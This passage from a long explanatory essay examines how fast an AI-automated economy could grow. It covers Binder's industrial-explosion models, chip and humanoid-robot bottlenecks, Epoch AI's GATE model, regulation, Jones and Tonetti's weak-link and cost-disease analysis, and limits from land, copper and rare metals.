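Even if the energy system could double in two weeks, the rest of the economy would take longer, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would limit its growth. Binder calculates that an economy using current production methods, but without the offices and other capital that only human workers need, could grow at a maximum rate of 115% a year before accounting for delays. Free energy would raise that rate only to about 150%, a doubling time of five and a half months.

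Binder expects that mining and smelting could keep pace with a much faster-growing energy system. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, which have longer supply chains and need more precise manufacturing. He can estimate physical minimums for energy and materials, but there is no comparable way to calculate the minimum time needed to build a chip factory and the hundreds of specialised machines inside it.

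Chips are a plausible bottleneck even at a doubling time of one year. The machines that print the most advanced circuits are very difficult to make, and it might not be possible to expand their production quickly at any price. Binder doubts that chips would limit growth, because they are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and the economy could make up for slow construction by building more chip factories at once. But he has not studied chipmaking in detail, and a problem with one specialised product can be missed in input-output tables, which average it with everything else its industry makes. An economy that could manage with older kinds of chip would be less vulnerable to this bottleneck.

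Living things reproduce much faster than any of these industrial systems. Some bacteria double in hours, and *The industrial explosion* notes that fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions. The interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* also uses biological replication to argue that doubling an economy every few months may be a conservative estimate.

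Organisms such as fruit flies show that physics permits complicated things to copy themselves in days. But fruit flies start with food that other organisms have made, and they produce only more fruit flies. An industrial economy has to make everything from power lines to computers, starting with rock, air and sunlight. Algae come closer because they can live on sunlight and simple chemicals. The fastest kinds double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that algae cannot generate electricity, build large stable structures or send energy over long distances.

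Nanotechnology might combine some of the speed of living things with the abilities of machines. It would still need conductors to move power and batteries to store it. Binder thinks an economy that moved and stored power on a large scale would take weeks to double its energy supply, however small its machines were. If the machines used energy where they collected it, the main limit would be the thickness of the solar film, and he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days.

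## Building such an industry from today's economy

Even if machines could do every job tomorrow, the economy would still make too few capital goods to grow at the rates in the previous section. Fast growth would have to begin in a small part of the economy.

Binder has modelled this transition too. In the simplest version, investors set up an automated sector that reinvests everything it produces. Each year it also receives a fixed share of the ordinary economy's output. If K is the automated sector's capital, g its own growth rate, Y the ordinary economy's yearly output and i the share that investors divert, then

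dK/dt = gK + iY

and, starting from nothing, after t years

K = (iY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose the ordinary economy produces 100 units a year and stays the same size. Let g be 56%, the rate for plants that run at their present hours, and let capital in both sectors be worth three years' output.

| Year | Total output if investors divert 13% | Total output if investors divert 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
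| 1 | 106 | 100.4 |
| 2 | 116 | 101 |
| 4 | 165 | 105 |
| 6 | 315 | 117 |
| 8 | 775 | 152 |
| 10 | 2,185 | 260 |

In the right-hand column, the automated sector grows 11-fold between years 1 and 4, but it starts so small that total output rises by less than 5%. Statistics on the whole economy would therefore show little sign of the boom until shortly before it began. Output first doubles after 4.7 years if investors divert 13%, after 9 years at 1% and after 13 years at 0.1%, so investing 130 times less makes the wait less than three times as long.

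About 13% of US output now goes into equipment, housing and other buildings. Diverting all of it to the new industry would shrink the ordinary economy, because nothing would be left to replace what wears out there. By contrast, assuming that the industry produces a third of the value of its capital each year understates its growth. To grow by 56% a year on its own output, it must produce more than half that value. With that correction, the first doubling takes just under four years if 13% of output is diverted.

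### Which industries grow first

Binder's fuller model divides the US economy into 71 industries, each limited by the equipment it already has. An imaginary planner chooses the investments that make the economy grow fastest while consumption stays at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes little of either and can use most of the new output to make more. Construction takes somewhat longer. Electricity and other utilities grow slowest, because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else needs energy.

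| Operating hours | Utilities double after | Quadruple after | Reach eight times after |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

These times include the cost of robots and computing, but they are based on the assumption that new equipment starts work immediately and all extra output is invested. If new capital takes half a year to come into use and the economy invests half its output, utilities in the round-the-clock case double after 4.3 years and again 2.3 years later. With a one-year delay and 30% of output invested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Investing more than about 70% of output makes no difference, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. Scrapping shops and offices for their materials saves a few months at most, since most existing buildings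 are homes or still in use.

Binder estimates that overall production would take several years to double, while electricity production would double in about four years and again in another two. Meanwhile, physical goods would become more expensive. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, idle factories would reopen, and more people might work in factories. Machine tools, the equipment that cuts and shapes metal parts, would be scarce from the start because robot makers need them too.

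Binder's model assumes a planner who knows exactly what to build. Real investors would lack that knowledge and might hesitate at first, and the first automated construction projects would probably be slow. But the economy may already have shifted towards automation and capital goods by the time machines can do every job, which would shorten the transition. Binder mentions both possibilities but does not model them.

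### Advanced chips

Binder doubts that advanced chips would limit growth, since the industry could start building more factories at once. In an online discussion of his work, one reader objected that nobody knows whether extra money can speed up such a complex industry, and that chips might become the limit at the fourth doubling even if they weren't at the first.

By Binder's central estimate of the computing needed to replace a worker, about 10 million chips could replace the US workforce. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, the total would be a billion chips.

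Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines needed to print circuits on the most advanced chips (Euronext, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*). Each machine is the size of a bus, takes months to assemble and costs up to €350 million, and ASML planned to make 60 in 2026 (ITdaily, *ASML aims to produce 60 EUV machines in 2026*). Customers wait more than a year for one. ASML plans to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). At that rate, capacity would double every 2.6 years. In October 2026 ASML said that this would not meet demand, and it is looking for ways to expand further (Evertiq, 2026, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*).

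If an automated economy needed chips in fixed proportion to everything else, and chip production grew by only 30% a year, the economy could not grow faster than that for long unless the chips improved. But the present pace is partly a choice. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* suggests that chipmakers, having lived through several booms and busts, may be expanding cautiously even though two memory makers expect shortages until 2028 or 2030. ASML has also expanded its plans. Its earlier goal was 80 EUV machines a year by 2028, while two increases of 30% would bring output to about 100. Part of the gain comes from shorter testing, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The company evidently had some slack, but raising growth from 30% to 100% would take far more than shorter testing.

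### Robots on sale in 2026

Robot production is growing much faster than chip production, though from a tiny base. Manufacturers shipped just over 13,000 humanoid robots in all of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. By the end of the third quarter, the year's total had passed 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

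Counts of humanoid robot shipments are rough. For the first half of 2026, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a world total of 19,100, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% go to entertainment, research and collecting training data, while 13%, or about 2,900 robots in half a year, go to manufacturing.

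Humanoid robot prices have already fallen a long way. AgiBot, the largest maker, shipped 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and had revenue of nearly $300 million, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is at most about $31,000 per robot, since some of the revenue may have come from other products. Binder assumes a similar price, $30,000, but for a robot that can do a worker's job, which today's models can't. Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus.

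In Binder's model, the economy has about 20 million robots four years after full automation. Market forecasts are far lower. TechNode reports one in which yearly shipments rise from 60,000 in 2026 to 500,000 by 2030, doubling every 16 months. At that pace, manufacturers would not make 20 million in a single year until about 2037. The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about demand. The forecasts assume that robots improve gradually, while Binder's robots can replace any worker and pay for themselves in weeks. He cites an analysis of parts suppliers which found that manufacturers could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged.

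### GATE and growth before full automation

Binder's model starts when machines can already do everything. Epoch AI's *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, 2025) models the years before that. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better chips and software. Some of the resulting computing power trains larger AI models, which can do a larger share of the economy's tasks. The rest runs "digital workers" that do those tasks and raise output, and the economy reinvests part of the gain in more computing. Expanding the stock of chips quickly costs extra, and a planner chooses how much to invest to make consumers as well off as possible over time.

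Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, with GATE's default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% once it can do 50–70%. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back more. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6. Under the standard formula, unlimited digital workers on 30% of tasks would then multiply the economy's effective labour by about 2.5 if displaced workers moved to the other tasks, and by 1.7 if they could not. With partial automation, output therefore grows towards a limit, and growth continues only if AI keeps taking over new tasks. In GATE it always does, because the model assumes that enough computing and research will eventually automate every task.

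Potlogea and Ho tested three changes that slow the model down:

- AI developers receive only part of the value of their research, so they invest less.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI will never do more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose a task to AI do not move to another one.

With all three, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it passes 30% only around full automation.

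Some of the model's other results are clearly wrong. In the default run, the world invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of its output, and grows by 23% in 2027. Investment is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so bringing full automation forward by even a year or two would be worth trillions. With the first two changes added, initial investment is still about 15% of world output, far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho call the 2027 growth figure extremely unlikely and say they can't tell which assumption causes most of the gap between the model's investment and actual investment.

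The model exaggerates growth because it leaves out robots and lets software alone replace a bricklayer. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), lists an omission with the opposite effect: the model does not let AI speed up any technology except chips and software. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper favourably, objects to the model's assumption that people and AI will always complement each other to the same degree. An AI system that now does routine work for an experienced lawyer might later supervise or replace the lawyer, and Golub suspects that allowing for such changes would alter many of the model's qualitative results. Epoch AI does not present the runs as forecasts. GATE is good evidence that growth could rise well before machines can do everything, but its dates and percentages deserve little weight.

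### Slow adoption and regulation

Neither model includes the years that firms may take to adopt a technology that already works. Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption matter little compared with the uncertainty about whether AI will match human workers in 2030 or 2050. He also expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or trains did, because adopting them would be more like hiring skilled staff. Generative AI has already spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* says that the roadblocks people expected have not appeared so far.

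That experience comes from software that people can use through a web browser. A factory needs a site, a power connection and usually several permits. A wait for each new factory does more harm than a single late start, because a late start only postpones growth, while repeated waits slow it. The two-industry economy of steel mills and machine factories grows by 70% a year when machines start work at once. Growth would fall to 26% if each machine waited three years for approval, and to 20% if each waited five. Ordinary planning rules could therefore keep growth below 30% a year for as long as they stayed in force, even if no government banned anything.

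Stopping growth altogether is harder, because it would take either a ban that held everywhere or an essential input whose supply no amount of money could increase. Chips have not proved to be such an input, since ASML is expanding and expects to expand further.

### Whether states could hold back

Binder argues that the same competition that makes it hard for any country to choose slow growth would also defeat a ban. If one US state banned the robots, investors would build in a neighboring state. Even if the United States and China both gave up the technology, they would have to prevent every other country from importing or developing the robots and the AI, and the temptation to use them would never fade. If a country with 1% of the world's industry doubled it every year while industry elsewhere did not grow, it would match the rest of the world in under seven years.

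But a small country could not start doubling its industry right away. In Binder's own transition model, growth starts slowly even in the United States, which makes many of its own machines. A small country would have to import machine tools and advanced chips, and the countries that sell them could refuse. Those countries would also have several years to notice and respond.

States have held back from powerful technologies before. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them. Most governments gave up biological weapons under a 1972 treaty, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a very large programme. Neither is a close precedent for an automated industry, which would make its owners rich, whereas nuclear weapons are expensive and earn nothing. Civil nuclear power is a better comparison because it produces something people want to buy, and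 only some countries have held back from it. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China went on building new ones.

The most relevant case is the chip industry, where export controls prevent ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China, according to Glitchwire's *ASML's 2026 forecast surge*. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. A few governments acting together can therefore slow down even a very large country. However, these controls are meant to keep a rival behind, and the countries imposing them are expanding their own chip production as fast as they can. The controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own machines, and they would stop working once it had them.

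The country that leads in AI might not industrialise fastest. Forethought's interview with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill raises the possibility that authoritarian states have a structural advantage in building industry, so one could lose the race to develop the AI and still industrialise fastest. A democracy that feared this would find it harder to keep its planning rules, let alone agree to a ban. An agreement to hold back has its best chance early, while the most advanced chips still depend on a single maker of EUV machines and no country has built an automated industry large enough to do without imports.

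## Tasks that machines cannot do or improve slowly

Making advanced chips is one possible weak link, meaning a necessary task that improves slowly. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist of Jones and Tonetti, argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer 2026) that weak links would delay most of the gains from AI. He still thinks AI may well speed up growth eventually.

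Computing is his main example. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Like Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones notes that earlier inventions did not speed up US growth, but they may have been necessary just to keep it from slowing, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). In slides for a May 2026 talk, he says it is pessimistic but possible that AI will do no more than keep growth from slowing.

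Economists also call this the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals that failed in cold weather and destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. One failed part can ruin the whole, which also makes an economy fragile. Jones warns that someone who used AI to attack a single link, such as the financial system, could do great harm long before most of AI's benefits arrived.

### What happens when some tasks become free

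Suppose that every product needs a machine task and a human task, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. Output Y is then given by

1/Y = a/M + b/H

where M is the amount of the machine task that gets done, H is the amount of the human task, and a and b are constants. The formula works like a job with two steps. If a form takes two minutes to type and eight minutes to check, each form takes ten minutes. Instant typing would cut this to eight minutes, so a clerk could finish 25% more forms, but no improvement in typing could achieve more than that.

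In a competitive market, the machine task's share of income, s, equals its share of the sum on the right. If the machine task becomes free and unlimited, a/M falls to zero and only b/H remains. Since b/H was a fraction 1 − s of the original sum, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. Output would double if tasks that account for 50% of income became free, and would rise 20-fold if those tasks accounted for 95%.

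*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the general formula for the gain, which is 1/(1 − s) raised to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The next table shows what the formula implies if everything else in the economy stays the same.

| Income share of the free tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.5% | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
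| 33% | +11% | +19% | +50% | 3.4 times |
| 50% | +19% | +35% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one, making any task free would make output infinite. Below one, the gain depends heavily on the exact elasticity, which nobody has measured for changes this large. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Jones's article in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, or 50% of inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. That result matches an elasticity of 0.2, but GDP would double if the elasticity were 0.5.

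Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5 in January 2026 and 0.3 in March. They rely on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those studies include cases where a machine takes over a worker's task, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower. Jones and Tonetti also cite computers' share of US business income, which rose to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3%, although chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily have replaced other inputs, its share should have risen. By contrast, customers have so far spent much more on AI computing as its price has fallen, but that might not last, just as the rise in computers' share ended after the late 1990s.

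The table also assumes that nobody changes jobs. Jones and Tonetti consider a case in which AI takes over cognitive work worth a third of GDP, leaving a third for other labour and a third for capital. With an elasticity of 0.3, output rises by 19%. But if the displaced workers all moved to the remaining jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, labour in those jobs would double and output would rise by 48%. The existing stock of machines would then limit output more than labour would.

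### Cost disease

Weak links get more expensive as everything else improves. Suppose an hour of work produces either one lamp or one hour of nursing, so that an hour of nursing costs as much as a lamp. If factories become ten times as productive, an hour of factory work produces ten lamps. Hospitals have to offer nurses roughly what factories would pay them, so an hour of nursing now costs as much as ten lamps, even though nurses are as productive as before. This rise in relative cost drives cost disease. If people keep buying nearly as much nursing as before, it takes up a growing share of their spending.

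The same thing can happen inside production. Suppose machines do tasks that earn 95% of income, and the amount of those tasks they can do doubles every year. People do the tasks that earn the other 5% and never get better at them. With an elasticity of one half, the economy develops as follows.

| Year | Machine tasks done (start = 1) | Their share of income | Total output (start = 1) | Growth over the following year |
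|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 8 | 70% | 5.9 | 54% |
| 5 | 32 | 37% | 12.5 | 23% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2% | 19.6 | 1% |

In the first section's example, measured growth slowed because people had nearly enough machine-made goods. Here, finished output itself stops growing, because the machines' work is useless until people have done their tasks.

Even so, output grows more than 12-fold in five years. A few tasks that only humans can ever do would therefore not rule out explosive growth, but they would limit how long it could last. Growth would rise much less if machines took over the 95% gradually. A 20-fold increase in output adds about 10 percentage points a year to growth if it is spread evenly over 30 years, and three if it is spread over a century.

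### Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how fast automation has removed weak links. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines as soon as machines become cheaper. At that moment both cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

They write productivity growth, meaning growth that does not come from using more capital or labour, as

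productivity growth = b + k × d

where k is capital's share of income, d is how much faster machines improve than people, and b covers everything else, including people's own improvement. For US private business since 1950, they estimate that k has averaged 0.35, d has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year and b has been at most −0.1%. Together these give growth of about 1.2% a year, almost all of it from better machines.

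Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of the growth in productivity after 1950 would not have happened if firms had kept improving their machines but had never automated another task. The tasks still done by people would have increasingly held back the rest of the economy.

To estimate these numbers, they needed to know which tasks firms had automated and when. Instead of hiring research assistants to search the literature, they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different years. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Firms automated an average of 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

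Jones and Tonetti say that ChatGPT's estimates are a "weak link" in the January version of the paper. Their tests support this. In the March version, the minimum for d falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported. The data would then no longer show that better machines caused most of the growth.

The second half of the paper simulates a future in which part of each year's output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Firms therefore automate more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Growth speeds up, but very slowly. The next table compares the two versions.

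| | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Output in 2040 compared with steady growth | 4% higher | 3% higher |
| Output in 2060 compared with steady growth | 19% higher | 13% higher |
| Past productivity growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 | 134% | 87% |

(A loss of more than 100% means productivity would have fallen.) Jones and Tonetti called the January version very preliminary and said its numbers would change. The March version is still marked preliminary.

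In the long run, the result depends on what happens to the last human tasks. They simulate three possibilities:

- **Machines eventually do everything.** All income goes to the owners of capital, and growth becomes explosive. With the January numbers, income becomes infinite in about two centuries, according to Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.
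- **People always do some of the tasks, 3% in the simulation.** Machine work becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, and capital's share of income falls to zero. Growth slows to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks.
- **Human tasks keep shrinking but never disappear.** Capital's share stays at a little over a third. In the January version growth still becomes explosive, but in the March version it very slowly approaches 19% a year.

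The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years, so no one could tell from this century's growth statistics which path the economy was on.

The January model behaves roughly like Roodman's equation with B = 0.4. Starting from growth of 1.4% a year, output becomes infinite after 1/(0.4 × 0.014) years, or nearly 180. Roodman's own B is only a little higher, at 0.55, but his curve becomes infinite by 2047 because it starts from growth much faster than the economy's actual rate. A modest increase in research productivity can make a large difference early on. When Jones and Tonetti raise it once, by 25%, output per person after 20 years is 22% above the trend instead of 4%. They call the 25% figure somewhat arbitrary, but many predictions about automated research involve far larger increases.

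They also simulate a much faster case, in which machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they did in the US computer industry between 1987 and 2017. In the March version, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people always have to do some essential tasks. In his slides from May, Jones calls this case "Moore's Law Everywhere" and gives slightly higher growth rates, rising from 4.7% to 13%.

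Moore's law is the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The simulation named after it is slower: its machines at first improve by about 10% a year and take seven years to double their productivity. Jones and Tonetti regard the two cases as extremes and expect reality to fall between them. But AI has recently been improving much faster than 10% a year, so if it could do most kinds of work, even their faster case might be too slow. For now, the US economy is growing at only about half the rate at which that case begins.

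### How fast automation would have to spread

The model also shows what rapid growth would require. When machines take over a task, the people who used to do it can move to the remaining tasks, which then get more labour each. As long as capital's share of income stays constant, output per person grows by roughly

g = h + x/(1 − σ)

where h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks and x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With h at 0.5%, x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, this gives 2.9%, slightly more than actual growth because other influences on productivity have been negative.

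For growth of 30% a year, the share of tasks done by people would have to fall at a rate of about 21% a year, 12 times the past rate. If people do 19% of tasks now, they would do only about 2.4% after ten years. The required rate is 15% if the elasticity is 0.5 and about 30% if it is zero. Weak links therefore make explosive growth harder but cannot prevent it if automation spreads fast enough, which agrees with Davidson and colleagues' finding about bottlenecks in research. Machines must also improve or become more numerous in the tasks they already do, or those tasks will become the new limit.

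Jones and Tonetti's simulations already include workers moving to the remaining tasks, so this is not a separate objection to their forecasts. The main disagreement is over x and whether it can stay high until hardly any human tasks are left.

The blog Bayesian Investor disputes using the past to estimate the elasticity. Earlier machines each did a few jobs, so engineers had to automate the economy piece by piece. An AI system that can learn almost any job might take over many tasks at once, and the paper's data, which end between 2017 and 2023, would show little sign of this. The author expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The elasticity would then hardly matter, because it limits growth only while some necessary tasks still require humans.

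Progress on cognitive work supports part of this argument. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has been doubling every few months, which is much faster than 1.7% a year. Evidence for physical work is much weaker, since few humanoid robots do factory work yet. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 desert race between driverless vehicles. Those cars lacked today's general-purpose AI for most of that time, but they show how long it can take to get machines to handle the last difficult situations.

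Workers can also still be needed after most of their job is automated. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. There are more radiologists now than there were then, and Jones explains that they do more than read scans. Tasks that look minor when people do them easily can turn out to be the hardest to automate.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several ways in which the model may be too pessimistic:

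- Inventors can concentrate on the tasks that hold everything else back. In the model, a new idea improves all machines according to a fixed pattern.
- AI may improve AI faster than it improves other technologies. The model has only one kind of idea, so it can't represent this.
- Digital workers could multiply much faster than people do.
- A better machine may help a person do a task instead of taking it over. In the model, a task belongs entirely to one or the other.

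The first suggestion is the most persuasive, because cost disease makes it profitable to automate the remaining tasks. In the earlier example, the human tasks' share of income rises from 5% to 98% in ten years, so a machine that could do them would be worth nearly the whole economy. But schools and hospitals have been getting more expensive for decades, and the reward for automating them has not yet been enough. Digital workers would help only if they could do tasks that other machines can't, since machines in the model already replace people perfectly once they are cheap enough. Coey acknowledges that proposing changes is much easier than building a better model.

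Jones is less sceptical about AI than readers might infer from his numbers. He expects it to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He thinks a change that takes 30 years can end up just as large as one that takes five.

It also matters which tasks are left. Jones and Tonetti list five that people may still do for several decades: helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor replies that machines will soon be able to do any of these that industrial expansion needs. Expansion most clearly needs rewiring, since factories depend on electricians. Business deals might matter too, but robots can build more robots without kindergarten teachers or professional athletes. An industrial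 explosion would therefore require nearly complete automation of mining, energy, construction and manufacturing, but not of the whole economy.

### Work that people want people to do

Some tasks might never be automated because customers prefer that people do them. Jones mentions the arts, music and sport. Computers have played chess better than any person for decades, but spectators still follow human champions. Better machines would not remove this kind of weak link, so it is the best reason to take seriously the scenario in which people always keep some tasks.

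How much a preference for human workers would limit growth depends on how many customers each worker can serve. A billion people can watch the same football match, so a richer world would not need many more footballers, but a nurse or a kindergarten teacher can look after only a few people at a time. If everyone insisted on human carers, the supply of care could grow only as fast as the number of carers, and care would take up a growing share of people's spending as other things became cheap.

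People's choices also depend on price. Most people now listen to recorded music far more often than they go to concerts, although many would say they prefer live performances. If a human carer cost a hundred times as much as a good machine, some families would choose the machine, but nobody knows how many because families haven't yet had to make that choice.

A strong preference for human work could keep GDP growth low even while the output of machines doubled every year, because the preference affects what people consume and not how factories operate. Few buyers of steel would mind that a robot had made it. Industrial expansion would slow much more if people insisted on controlling production itself, for instance by requiring a human engineer to inspect every new factory. New factories could then be added only as fast as engineers could inspect them.

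## Land, minerals, energy and heat on Earth

Even if machines could do every task, they would still need land, which in economics includes ores and energy, and their heat would have to escape from the planet. The more easily machines can replace land, the less it would hold back growth.

### A fixed input in the growth model

Under full automation, production needs only capital and land. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, capital can make up for scarce land. If it is below one, land limits how far output can grow, as labour can today. Trammell and Korinek, citing work by Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz, note that in this second case land's share of income rises towards 100%.

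If the elasticity is exactly one, land's share stays constant:

Y = A × K^a × N^(1−a)

Here A is technology again, and a is the income share of everything except land. The amount of land never changes, so output grows at the rate

g(Y) = g(A) + a × g(K)

In the long run capital grows as fast as output, because investment is a share of output. Replacing g(K) with g(Y) and rearranging gives

g(Y) = g(A)/(1 − a)

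With a land share of 5%, technical progress of 1% a year produces growth of 20% a year. Before automation, when capital's share is about 33%, the same progress produces growth of only 1.5%. Without technical progress, output eventually levels off.

The next table shows how much the results depend on land's share. The last column assumes, as before, that capital starts out worth three years' output, with 25% reinvestment and 5% wear.

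| Land's share of income | Long-run growth with 1% technical progress | Where output levels off without progress (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | about 16,000 |
| 10% | 10% | about 100 |
| 20% | 5% | about 8 |

With a 5% share, land slows growth very gradually. Without technical progress, a thousandfold rise in output reduces the output of each machine by only 30%. If machines at first produced output equal to their own value every year and owners reinvested 80% of output, growth would fall from 75% to about 51% a year.

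Growth can also take a very long time to reach its long-run rate. With 1% technical progress, the economy in the first row starts growing at about 4% a year and needs about 80 years to reach 10%, because its machines produce only a third of their value each year. For the first few decades, the output of each machine affects growth much more than land does.

Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5% and find no clear rise. It is unclear whether the share would stay that low if output grew a thousandfold. By Maddison's estimates, world output grew only about 50-fold between 1820 and 2001, and people also got much better at farming and mining over that period, which may have kept land's share from rising.

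If the elasticity of substitution between land and other inputs were below one, land would cap output however much the other inputs grew. Without better technology, the cap would be 20 times today's output at an elasticity of 0.5 and 8,000 times at 0.75. Land's 5% share of income today is consistent with any of these outcomes, so the 20% growth rate is only an illustration.

Trammell and Korinek doubt that a strict limit will matter in the foreseeable future. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the ground, and the rare-earth metals used in electronics occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust. But a 5,000-fold increase is only about 12 doublings, which would take nearly three centuries at today's growth rate and about 12 years in an economy that doubled every year.

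Davidson and Hadshar also guess, in *The industrial explosion*, that resources will not be the bottleneck. They argue that shortages have never capped GDP growth, because people used resources more efficiently, found substitutes or improved mining. One commenter replied that people spent most of history at the Malthusian limit, where the food supply held down the population. Davidson and Hadshar's argument fits the past two centuries but not the thousands of years before them.

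### Copper, iron and rarer metals

Miners generally take the best ores first. In *The AI industrial explosion*, Binder assumes that if an ore contains half as much metal, miners must process twice as much rock with twice as much equipment. He estimates how much more equipment each tonne of metal would require in a larger economy with today's technology.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times |
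|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Rare earths (dysprosium) | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Higher mining costs for metals barely affect his growth rates. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment, his central growth rate would only fall from 79% to 77% a year. Mining is about 4% of the supply chain for investment goods, and iron, the metal an industrial economy needs most, is plentiful.

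Copper could still run short. The average ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 but only about 0.5% now. Binder assumes that nearly all of the 800 million tonnes mined so far is still in use, so an economy ten times as large would need about 8 billion tonnes. That would require mining another 7.2 billion, but he cites estimates that only 5 to 6 billion remain, including undiscovered deposits. Below a concentration of about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary minerals, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder acknowledges that his extrapolation probably fails near that concentration.

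An economy ten times as large would therefore have to replace some of its copper, most likely with aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one to carry the same current, but it weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium.

Dysprosium, which helps the magnets in electric motors withstand heat, is harder to replace. It occurs mixed with other rare earths, so miners would have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted, and store or discard the rest. Motors can use ordinary ferrite magnets instead, but these store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

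Binder does not estimate gold and silver separately. One reader of his work calculated that extracting the amount of both metals that the world now produces each year from common rock instead would cost more than annual world output. That is plausible. A thousand tonnes of ordinary rock contain about 4 grams of gold, so producing 3,000 tonnes of gold a year would mean processing about 750 billion tonnes of rock. At $150 per tonne of rock, the gold alone would cost about $110 trillion, close to annual world output.

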